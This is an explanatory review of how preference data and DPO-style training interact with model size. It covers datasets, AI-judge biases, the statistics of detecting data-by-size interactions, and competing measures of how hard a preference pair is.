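# Does model size change which preference data matter for alignment?

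## Preference data, alignment training and model size

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large corpus. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, good or bad, so developers train it further to make its answers closer to the ones people want. In this literature, "alignment" usually means that later training. Much of it uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers like this format because people can often say which of two answers is better when they could not easily write an excellent answer themselves.

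People supply some of the labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Many of the other labels come from capable AI models that developers prompt to score or compare responses. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, argue for AI labels because they cost less, and add that the labels improve as the judging models do. For some prompts, such as a maths problem with a known answer, a program can check the responses without a human or AI judge.

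These labels are all imperfect evidence of which answer is better. Bai and colleagues agreed with their own crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### From pairs to a training loss

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example responses so that it learns to answer prompts. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) found that a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model learned nothing useful from preference training without SFT first.

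To learn from pairs, one needs a link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a labeller picks one of them. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, called a reward, and sets

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

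Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

A reward model is a network that computes $r$. Developers typically take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The trained reward model can score any pair. The chosen response's score minus the rejected one's is called the external reward margin because it comes from a separate model, not the one being trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, for drifting away from the SFT model it started from.

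Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the best possible model under the RLHF objective has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The awkward quantity is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), here for one pair:

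$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]}_{\text{implicit reward margin}}\Big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The term $g(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, where $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained. It is positive for the chosen response $y_w$ or the rejected response $y_l$ if training has made that response more likely. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the difference $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$, scaled by $\beta$, the implicit reward margin. The outer function $-\log\sigma$ turns a large positive margin into a loss near zero and a negative margin into a large loss.

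Before the first training step, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, however easy or hard it is. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. Over a 200-token response, this is a change of about 2.5% in each token's probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin becomes 1 and the loss about 0.31. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same change gives a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.64. Tunstall and colleagues used 0.1, while Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used 0.01, so raw margins from different papers can't be compared directly.

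The margin also controls how much each pair changes the weights. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss includes a factor of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, about 0.27 at a margin of 1, and about 0.73 at a margin of −1. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin soon has little effect on the weights. A pair that it keeps ordering wrongly keeps a factor close to the maximum of 1, whether it is a subtle pair worth learning or a mislabelled one. DPO cannot distinguish these two cases, which is a large part of why researchers disagree about hard pairs.

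The implicit margin differs between models and changes from one training step to the next, while the external margin stays fixed once a reward model has scored the pair.

### The datasets that recur

Much of this research uses UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, ranging from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs by taking the response with the highest mean score for each prompt as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. They used a random response instead of the worst one because it gave more variety and a harder task. In the resulting dataset, UltraFeedback-binarized, the score gap between the chosen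 and rejected responses therefore depends on chance in many pairs.

Combining four scores into one label also assumes a particular view of what "better" means. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the binarized label on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, but a scorer trained for safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. A model that fits these labels perfectly therefore learns one particular trade-off between helpfulness and caution.

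Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, from the data company Argilla, is far smaller, with roughly 7,000 pairs, so it is convenient for experiments that need many training runs. Gao and colleagues describe it as high-quality, in contrast to UltraFeedback-binarized, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs.

HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless") is a human-labelled dataset that Bai and colleagues collected, mostly using responses from 52-billion-parameter models. It has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so training treats the other reply as the better one. Bai and colleagues did not expect the workers to check facts, and note that workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

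### Tests and their judges

Researchers test whether one subset of preference pairs is better than another by training a model on each and comparing the results. The most common benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which the tested model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer a fixed set of 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that exactly matched GPT-4 Turbo would score 50%. With 805 prompts, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.8 percentage points for win rates near 50% (treating each prompt as an independent win or loss), so a gap of one or two points between subsets is weak evidence unless several runs agree.

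*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts filtered for difficulty from 200,000 real user queries. The judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, in both orders, using a five-point scale. Evaluating a model costs about $20.

Such a judge's verdicts reflect its own preferences, which serve as a cheap proxy for people's. The proxy is decent on average but distorted in known ways, of which length bias is the best studied. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with itself, changing only the instruction about how wordy to be. Its win rate against its ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when they asked for concise answers to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They corrected for this with a regression that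 splits the judge's verdicts into parts due to the model, the difference in length and the prompt, then sets the length part to zero. With this correction, the win rates in the same experiment ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena-Hard has a similar correction for length and formatting.

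Newer judges still tend to favour longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, and ten of the twelve favoured longer responses more often than the annotators did. The bias varies by judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, so a fair judge should call a tie. It measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was near zero. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer, at −0.12, but that is a difference of six pairs and so weak evidence of a preference.

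If the chosen responses in one subset of preference data are longer, a model trained on that subset will probably write longer answers, and a judge that isn't corrected for length may then overrate the subset's quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method tends towards longer responses.

Reward models also need testing, since researchers use them both to select pairs and to judge results. The standard test is *RewardBench* (2024), which has prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model is right if it scores the chosen response higher. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to have worse results in later RLHF training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor that uses mostly new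 human prompts and, in most of its domains, has one right answer among four. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

### What "larger" can mean

"Scale" can mean at least three things. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the network; a "7B" model has about seven billion. Pretraining compute is the total arithmetic done during pretraining, which grows with both the parameter count and the amount of text. Measured ability is how well the finished model does on tests.

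A smaller model can match or outperform a larger one. Tunstall and colleagues note that developers now train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, which makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. Their starting model, Mistral 7B, matches a 34-billion-parameter LLaMA model on many benchmarks. Among the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B scored 46.5 on their main accuracy measure, while the older Qwen2.5-72B scored 38.6. On RewardBench 2, the best reward model has 8 billion parameters and scores 84.1, ahead of 70-billion-parameter models at 76.5 and 76.1.

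Parameter count is still informative when the training recipe stays the same. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.1 at two sizes, and the 70B model scored 76.1 while the 8B model scored 72.8. Gao and colleagues also vary size within a single family, using Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Comparing models within a family is sensible, but parameters, compute and ability tend to rise together there, so a difference between the 3B and 14B models doesn't show which of these three factors caused it.

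### Why small models do most of the testing

The reason is the cost of computing time. Tunstall and colleagues' runs on a 7B model each took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours. Comparing 20 subsets with three repeats each would take 60 such runs, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 processor-hours. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so the same study on a 70B model would cost about ten times as much. Scoring individual pairs carefully is expensive even for small models. Influence scores use gradients to estimate each pair's effect on validation performance, and Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours on one H100 processor to compute them for 5,000 pairs and a 1B model.

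Developers deciding which preference data to buy, keep or discard have a strong incentive to test the data on a small model and apply the result to a larger one. That works only if the result holds at the larger size, and at least one finding about alignment training did not. Bai and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF made the small models worse at a range of standard language tasks, whereas the 13B and 52B models improved on those tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples and held steady when it did. In a footnote, they warn that extrapolating from alignment work on small models alone could be misleading. Their finding concerns the effect of the training as a whole, and the value of particular subsets of the data, meaning how much each one changes a model's measured alignment, could behave differently. Only experiments can show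 whether the preference pairs that most improve a small model's alignment also most improve a larger one's.

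## What it means for a subset to matter more at one size than another

The value of a subset of preference pairs depends on the model, how it is trained and the test used to score it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) make this point about machine learning in general in *Data Shapley*. They write $V(S, \mathcal{A})$ for the score of a model trained on data $S$ with learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$. A data point's value then depends on the algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data, so the same point can matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network.

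To study the effect of model size, we can split the algorithm into a model and a recipe. Let $V(S; M, R)$ be the score of model $M$ after preference training on data $S$ with recipe $R$, on a stated measure such as the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The recipe includes the loss, $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The value of a subset is the change in $V$ from training on it, adding it or removing it. Testing a claim about size means varying $M$ while holding the recipe and the measure fixed.

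The effect of model size is hard to isolate when models also differ in how they were trained and judged. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B through small add-on weight matrices (a method called LoRA) with a learning rate of 0.0002, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. They trained all the weights of their Pythia models, which have 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with a learning rate 400 times lower and a different judge. These differences don't affect the study's purpose, which was to compare selection methods within each model. But its Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B results differ in model family, training recipe and judge as well as size.

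Training models of different sizes with the same recipe isn't automatically a fair comparison, since a learning rate that suits a 1B model may be a poor one for a 70B model. The subset that is better under a shared recipe could differ from the one that is better when each model uses its own best recipe.

### Training on a subset, adding it and removing it

With the model and recipe fixed, there are three common ways to measure what a subset $S$ is worth:

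$$\text{alone: } V(S)-V(\varnothing) \qquad \text{added to } D\text{: } V(D\cup S)-V(D) \qquad \text{removed from } D\text{: } V(D)-V(D\setminus S)$$

Here $V(\varnothing)$ is the score of the SFT model before any preference training. All three are positive if the subset helps. Removing $S$ from a dataset measures what $S$ adds to the rest of the data, so removal differs from addition only in the background data. Changing that background can completely change the result.

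Suppose a dataset has three parts. P and Q each hold 5,000 pairs that reward clear explanations of similar maths problems, and R holds everything else. The SFT model scores 20. Training it on P alone gives 30, and training it on R alone gives 26. Adding P, Q or both to R gives 32, because the model learns the same thing from P and Q. P therefore adds 10 points alone and 6 points when combined with R, but removing it from the full dataset changes the score by 0. The same is true of removing Q, but a developer who drops both because of those zeros loses 6 points.

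*Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) describes the extreme case of two exact duplicates, where removing one leaves many kinds of model unchanged but removing both changes them a lot. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain that near-duplicates each look highly valuable on their own, so a rule that picks the examples with the highest individual scores fills its selection with repeats. Examples can also be worth more together than apart. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that this happens with two similar inputs that have different labels, because together they locate the boundary between those labels.

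Real preference data produce the same kind of disagreement, with some pairs helping when used alone but hurting when added to others. For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues' selection rule keeps 64% of the UltraFeedback training pairs and drops the rest. They measured win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts against the SFT model, which would score 50% against itself. Training on only the dropped pairs gave 61.2%, about 11 points above that baseline. Training on only the kept pairs gave 87.1%, and adding the dropped pairs lowered this by about 9 points, to 78.4%. The full-data run also takes about 1.6 times as many training steps as the run on kept pairs, which may explain part of the loss. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern.

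Ghorbani and Zou solve this by averaging over backgrounds. A subset's Shapley value, a measure they borrow from game theory, is its average contribution across the possible combinations of the other subsets. If R is always present, P and Q get 3 points each in the invented example. This is a sensible way to share out credit, and Ghorbani and Zou had in mind paying people for their data. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether to drop P from a single dataset. It also takes a lot of compute, because ten subsets have 1,024 combinations and each needs its own training run, although random sampling reduces the number.

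Removing a single example gives the leave-one-out effect, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces to 1982 work by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg. Measuring it for every example takes one training run per example, plus one on the full data. Tunstall and colleagues needed 32 to 64 processor-hours per run for a 7B model. At that rate, measuring the effect for all 48,908 pairs in Zhang and colleagues' training set would take 1.6 to 3.1 million processor-hours. Researchers use influence scores to avoid this retraining.

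Even with unlimited computing time, the effect of one pair among nearly 50,000 would be far too small to see in a win rate. Any example with a near-duplicate would also look worthless. When Ghorbani and Zou used leave-one-out values to search for mislabelled examples, the method worked reasonably well for a logistic regression but only about as well as random inspection for two other models. Whole subsets are more practical for comparing model sizes.

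A comparison across sizes has to use one of these measures, with the same background, at every size. If one team trains a 1B model on a subset alone and another removes that subset from a large dataset at 70B, they may get opposite results for reasons unrelated to size. Size could also make P redundant. If a larger model has already learned from pretraining what P teaches, P will add little to it, much as it would if Q were in the dataset.

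### Four effects of size

The table shows invented win rates for two subsets, A and B, each used alone. The small model has one row, and the large model has four rows showing different possible outcomes.

| | SFT model | Trained on A | Trained on B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 30 | 26 | +4 |
| Large model: all scores rise together | 40 | 50 | 46 | +4 |
| Large model: the gap shrinks | 40 | 50 | 49 | +1 |
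| Large model: the ranking reverses | 40 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| Large model: B becomes harmful | 40 | 42 | 38 | +4 |

If increasing model size raises the scores for every subset by the same amount, it does not change which data to choose. A plot of such results may show much higher bars for the large model than for the small one, but it is not evidence that larger models need different preference pairs.

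If the gap shrinks, A is still the right choice but is worth less. Some shrinkage comes from the win-rate scale, because gaps get compressed as win rates approach the 100% limit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an extra reward of about 0.4 raises a model's win rate from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only about 93%. Two subsets could therefore differ by the same amount in reward at both sizes but by very different amounts in win rate. Stretching or compressing a scale doesn't change the order of the scores on it, so a reversal is stronger evidence than a smaller gap.

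A helpful subset can become harmful without changing the gap between A and B. In the last row, A leads by the same 4 points as at the small size, but B now leaves the model worse than no preference training. This is visible only in the SFT column, so readers can't detect harm in a study that never reports the starting model's score. A reversed ranking also doesn't imply harm, since both subsets still help in the fourth row, where the ranking reverses.

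### When the order flips

Write $V_s$ for scores at the small size and $V_L$ for scores at the large one. Suppose A leads at the small size by $m = V_s(A) - V_s(B)$. Let $g(A) = V_L(A) - V_s(A)$ be the gain that comes with size for a model trained on A, and $g(B)$ the same for B. Then A's lead at the large size is

$$V_L(A) - V_L(B) = m - \big[g(B) - g(A)\big]$$

The order flips exactly when B's gain exceeds A's by more than $m$, or $g(B) - g(A) > m$. In the reversal row, A gains 17 points and B gains 24. The difference of 7 exceeds A's original lead of 4, so A ends up 3 points behind.

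This condition is simple arithmetic, but it shows what a small-model experiment leaves out. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) derive the same condition for pretraining losses, where they observed such flips. They point out that more precise measurements at the small size improve the estimate of $m$ but do not determine the relative change. A developer could repeat a 1B comparison a hundred times and know A's lead to a tenth of a point, but still have no measurement of $g(B) - g(A)$.

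A narrow lead of one subset over another is more likely to flip between model sizes than a wide one. As an invented example, suppose that the relative gain $g(B) - g(A)$ is normally distributed across many pairs of subsets, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. A lead of 1 point then flips about 37% of the time, and a lead of 6 points about 2% of the time. A list of subsets with nearly equal scores will therefore change order between sizes even if size has only modest effects. A change in ranking is hard to interpret without the size of the leads, and the lead at the large size measures how much a developer would lose by choosing the wrong subset.

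For example, two of Zhang and colleagues' simpler selection rules keep the pairs with the largest score gaps, one using GPT-4's scores and the other a reward model's. On the AlpacaEval prompts after DPO, the reward-model rule led by 0.8 points on Pythia-410M, trailed by 0.1 on Pythia-1.4B and led by 3.8 on Pythia-2.8B. Formally, the ranking reverses twice, but we would need to know how large a difference chance alone would produce before believing either reversal.

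### The precision of a difference of differences

In statistics, an interaction is present when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here the two factors are the subset and the model size, and the interaction is the change in A's lead:

$$I = \big[V_L(A) - V_L(B)\big] - \big[V_s(A) - V_s(B)\big] = g(A) - g(B)$$

Any claim that different data matter at different sizes is a claim about $I$, which involves four measured scores, each with its own noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives standard errors by treating test prompts as a random sample from a larger population. For one AlpacaEval 2 win rate near 50%, the standard error is the 1.8 points given earlier (more exactly, $\sqrt{0.25/805} \approx 1.76$ points). The squared standard errors of independent measurements add, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times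 1.76 \approx 2.5$ points, and the difference between two such differences has a standard error of $2 \times 1.76 \approx 3.5$ points.

At the usual 5% significance level, an estimate has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 6.9 points. So interactions below about 7 points are not detectable from single independent runs. Even a true interaction of exactly 7 would reach significance only about half the time. To catch one 80% of the time, it would need to be nearly 10 points. (Miller notes that this formula overstates the error somewhat for fractional scores such as AlpacaEval 2's.)

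The two Pythia reversals correspond to interactions of 1.0 and 3.9 points. Both are below the threshold, which is closer to 6 points than 7 at win rates of 70% to 80%.

A common mistake is to test each size separately instead of testing the interaction, which is the difference between the gaps at the two sizes. Suppose A beats B by 6 points at 7B and by 3 points at 70B, each with a standard error of 2.5. The gap is significant at 7B and not at 70B, but the interaction is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is less than one standard error from zero. These results therefore don't show that the choice of data stops mattering at 70B, or even that it matters less there.

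#### Shared prompts

The calculation so far assumes that each score comes from its own set of prompts. In practice all four models answer the same 805, and some prompts are easy for all of them while others are hard for all of them. Miller recommends taking the difference on each prompt first and then averaging, so that this shared part cancels. If every two of the four models have a correlation of $\rho$ between their scores on individual prompts, the standard error of the interaction becomes

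$$\text{SE}(I) = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.25\,(1-\rho)}{805}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points and the threshold from about 7 to about 5. This improvement requires no extra data, but readers can't calculate it from average scores alone, so researchers have to report the correlations or the individual results.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces the variance of a score. Miller splits this variance into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from randomness in the answers, and only the second part shrinks with more answers. In an example where prompts range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. The judge adds randomness too. *SGDPO* (2025) submitted identical responses to the judge more than once and found that scores varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench,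 another benchmark with an AI judge.

Even with these refinements, AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, is too small to detect small interactions reliably. Detecting a 3-point interaction 80% of the time takes about 8,700 prompts with independent sets, or about 4,400 with shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5.

#### Training seeds

Testing on more prompts measures a given trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced the same model. Each run depends on a random seed, which sets things like the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test that varied only the seed and kept the data, recipe and benchmark fixed. Variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote.

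*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run with three seeds each, using a form of DPO in which the model generates new responses during training and a judge labels them. For Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback prompts, the standard deviation of the win rate across seeds ranged from 0.1 to 2.7 points. Many of the smaller models had standard deviations of 1 to 5 points, and a few had much larger ones. Llama-3.2-3B, trained for harmlessness with a weak reward model and randomly selected pairs, averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Oh and colleagues attribute such spreads to individual seeds on which training collapsed. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but seed noise can clearly be as large as prompt noise or larger.

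The next table adds a seed standard deviation of 2.5 points to the earlier calculation, which is moderate by the standards of these two studies. This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the spread between seeds already includes some of the randomness in the answers.

| Design for two subsets and two sizes | Training runs | Standard error of the interaction | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
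| No seed noise, separate prompts | 4 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| No seed noise, shared prompts (correlation 0.5) | 4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Seed noise, shared prompts, 1 seed each | 4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Seed noise, shared prompts, 3 seeds each | 12 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Seed noise, shared prompts, 10 seeds each | 40 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

With one run per combination, variation between seeds adds more noise than sharing prompts removes. Getting back to the 7-point threshold takes several seeds per combination, and half of those runs are at the larger size, which requires more compute.

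Researchers can also pair runs by seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports the gain from DPO over SFT within each of five seeds, and the variation across seeds was much smaller than the gain itself. Pairing works when the seed affects both runs in the same way. Two runs on different subsets can share an SFT model and the same initial LoRA weights, so random variation from those sources cancels. They can't share a data order, because the data differ. Using the same seed at 7B and 70B doesn't affect the two runs in the same way, so pairing by seed can make the estimated gap at each size more precise but can't cancel random variation between sizes.

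Zhang and colleagues also held out 20% of UltraFeedback as a validation set, chosen at random within bands of GPT-4 score margin so that it resembled the rest. Adding those pairs back to the training set lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on the AlpacaEval prompts from 78.4% to 73.2%, while Qwen3-8B's went from 63.9% to 63.8%. Zhang and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign that UltraFeedback contains many low-quality pairs. That could explain why more of the same data doesn't help, but not why it would lower one model's win rate by 5 points. Seed noise and the longer training run are both plausible reasons for the drop. If the added pairs had been a subset with a distinctive theme, the same results would have looked like evidence that the subset harms Llama and not Qwen.

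Published error bars are also often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing whole rankings

With many subsets, one can compare their whole order at two sizes. Spearman's rank correlation does this with a single number. Rank the $n$ subsets at each size, let $d_i$ be the difference between subset $i$'s two ranks, and compute

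$$\rho_{\text{rank}} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. If the large model ranks five subsets in the same order as the small model except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9, but the small model has picked the wrong subset as best. If only the third and fifth are swapped, the correlation drops to 0.6, but the small model has picked the right one. A high rank correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the best subset. It is also weak evidence when there are few subsets, because unrelated orders of five reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and unrelated orders of three match perfectly one time in six.

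The correlation also depends on how different the subsets are. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trains small and large models on each of ten pretraining datasets and correlates their losses. Six of the datasets come from single sources, such as Wikipedia. When sources are very different, the best one for a given test is likely to be the same for models of any size. Ten slices of UltraFeedback with similar average quality would be much harder to rank, so a high correlation across the pretraining datasets doesn't imply a high correlation across the slices.

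Noise, by contrast, makes rankings look less stable than they are. Suppose the true values of the subsets have a standard deviation of 2 points and each measurement has noise of 2 points. Half of the variance in the measured values is then noise, so the expected correlation between two sets of measurements is about 0.5 even if size changes nothing. A rank correlation of 0.5 between 7B and 70B would then be no evidence of a size effect. The right baseline is the correlation between two sets of runs at the same size with different seeds. Khaddaj and colleagues met this problem in a related task, predicting an image model's loss from the subset of data it trained on. On ImageNet, their predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.21 with the actual losses, and they name randomness in retraining as one reason.

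### Comparing selections

Some studies don't train the larger model on each subset at all. They score every pair with two models, keep the best-scoring share for each, and check how many pairs the two selections have in common. Zhang and colleagues use the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared pairs by the size of the smaller selection:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

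The overlap runs from 0 to 1, but even unrelated selections overlap by chance. If two people each pick 64% of a dataset at random, any pair in the first selection has a 64% chance of being in the second, so the average overlap is 0.64. On a dataset of 48,908 pairs, the overlap would almost always be within 0.004 of that. It can't fall below 0.44, because two selections of 64% must share at least 28% of the dataset.

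A fairer measure divides the overlap's distance above chance by the largest possible distance. For two selections that each keep a share $p$, this is $(\text{overlap} - p)/(1 - p)$. An overlap of 0.70 becomes 0.67 if each selection keeps 10% of the data, and 0.17 if each keeps 64%. For Qwen3-0.6B, Zhang and colleagues report an overlap of 0.78 between the pairs selected by exact influence scores and those selected by their rule that needs less compute. The corrected value would be 0.67 if both selections kept a third of the pairs, but only 0.39 if both kept 64%.

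Even a corrected overlap measures only how much two models agree on which pairs to keep, not how much their disagreement affects the trained model. Two random 64% selections differ in more than a third of their pairs, yet on average they are equally good training data. If a 1B model and a 70B model select different pairs, the 70B model might still do just as well on the 1B model's selection. Finding out requires training the 70B model on each selection.

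## Easy and hard preference pairs: competing measures and conflicting results

Many methods for choosing preference pairs rank them by difficulty and keep either the hardest or the easiest. Studies of both approaches report better models, but they don't all define "hard" the same way. In a hard pair, a judge may see little difference between the two responses, the difference may be clear to the judge but not to the model, or the label may be wrong.

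### Four measures of difficulty

The external reward margin is the difference between the scores that a separate scorer gives to a pair's two responses, and a small margin marks the pair as hard. The margin depends on the scorer but not on the model being trained. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratings that come with the dataset, so it needs no extra scoring. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on the whole dataset and scores the same pairs with it.

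The implicit reward margin depends on the model in training, but it is zero for every pair at the start, so it can't be used in that form to choose data. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute it with a different 8B model that has already had preference training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use the starting model but drop the frozen copy from the formula. They score each response by its average log-probability per token times a constant, a formula borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO. The resulting margin measures which response the model already assigns a higher probability per token, whereas DPO's margin measures only what training has changed.

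Gao and colleagues define the learned step as the point in training after which the model reliably prefers the chosen response. If $m_t$ is the implicit margin at step $t$, then

$$\text{learned step} = \min\{\,s : m_t > 0.4 \text{ for all } t > s\,\}$$

They measure it on held-out pairs so that the order in which the model sees the data doesn't affect the result. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, a margin of 0.4 means training has moved the two log-probabilities 40 apart. This measure depends on a whole training run, and it takes a lot of work because it requires checking every pair after every update.

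As a substitute for the learned step, they use validation loss, which takes less compute to measure. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO and compute each model's DPO loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair, and use the average loss as the pair's difficulty. Across four starting models, this average had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the learned step. Validation loss depends on the starting model and the training recipe, but it is fixed before the final training run begins.

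The DPO loss falls as the implicit margin rises, so ranking pairs by a single model's loss reverses their ranking by its implicit margin. A pair with a high validation loss has a low or negative implicit margin under a model that wasn't trained on it, which is very close to what Qi and colleagues call hard.

The sign of the margin also matters. Lin, Huang and their colleagues take absolute values, while Qi and colleagues keep the sign. A pair with an implicit margin of −5 is among the hardest in a signed ranking and among the easiest in an absolute one.

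### One pair, several verdicts

Huang and colleagues give an example from a dataset labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. The prompt contains a passage, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to reply "No answer" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. It doesn't, so "No answer" is correct. ArmoRM nevertheless scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher, so the wrong answer became the chosen response. Gemma-2-9B, the model they planned to train, gave the wrong answer an implicit score of −8.9 and "No answer" a score of −3.4, for a margin of −5.5.

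This pair is easy by external margin, because the scorer gives the two responses very different scores. It is very hard by signed implicit margin. It looks easy again by absolute implicit margin, because the model strongly prefers one response, which in this case is the right one.

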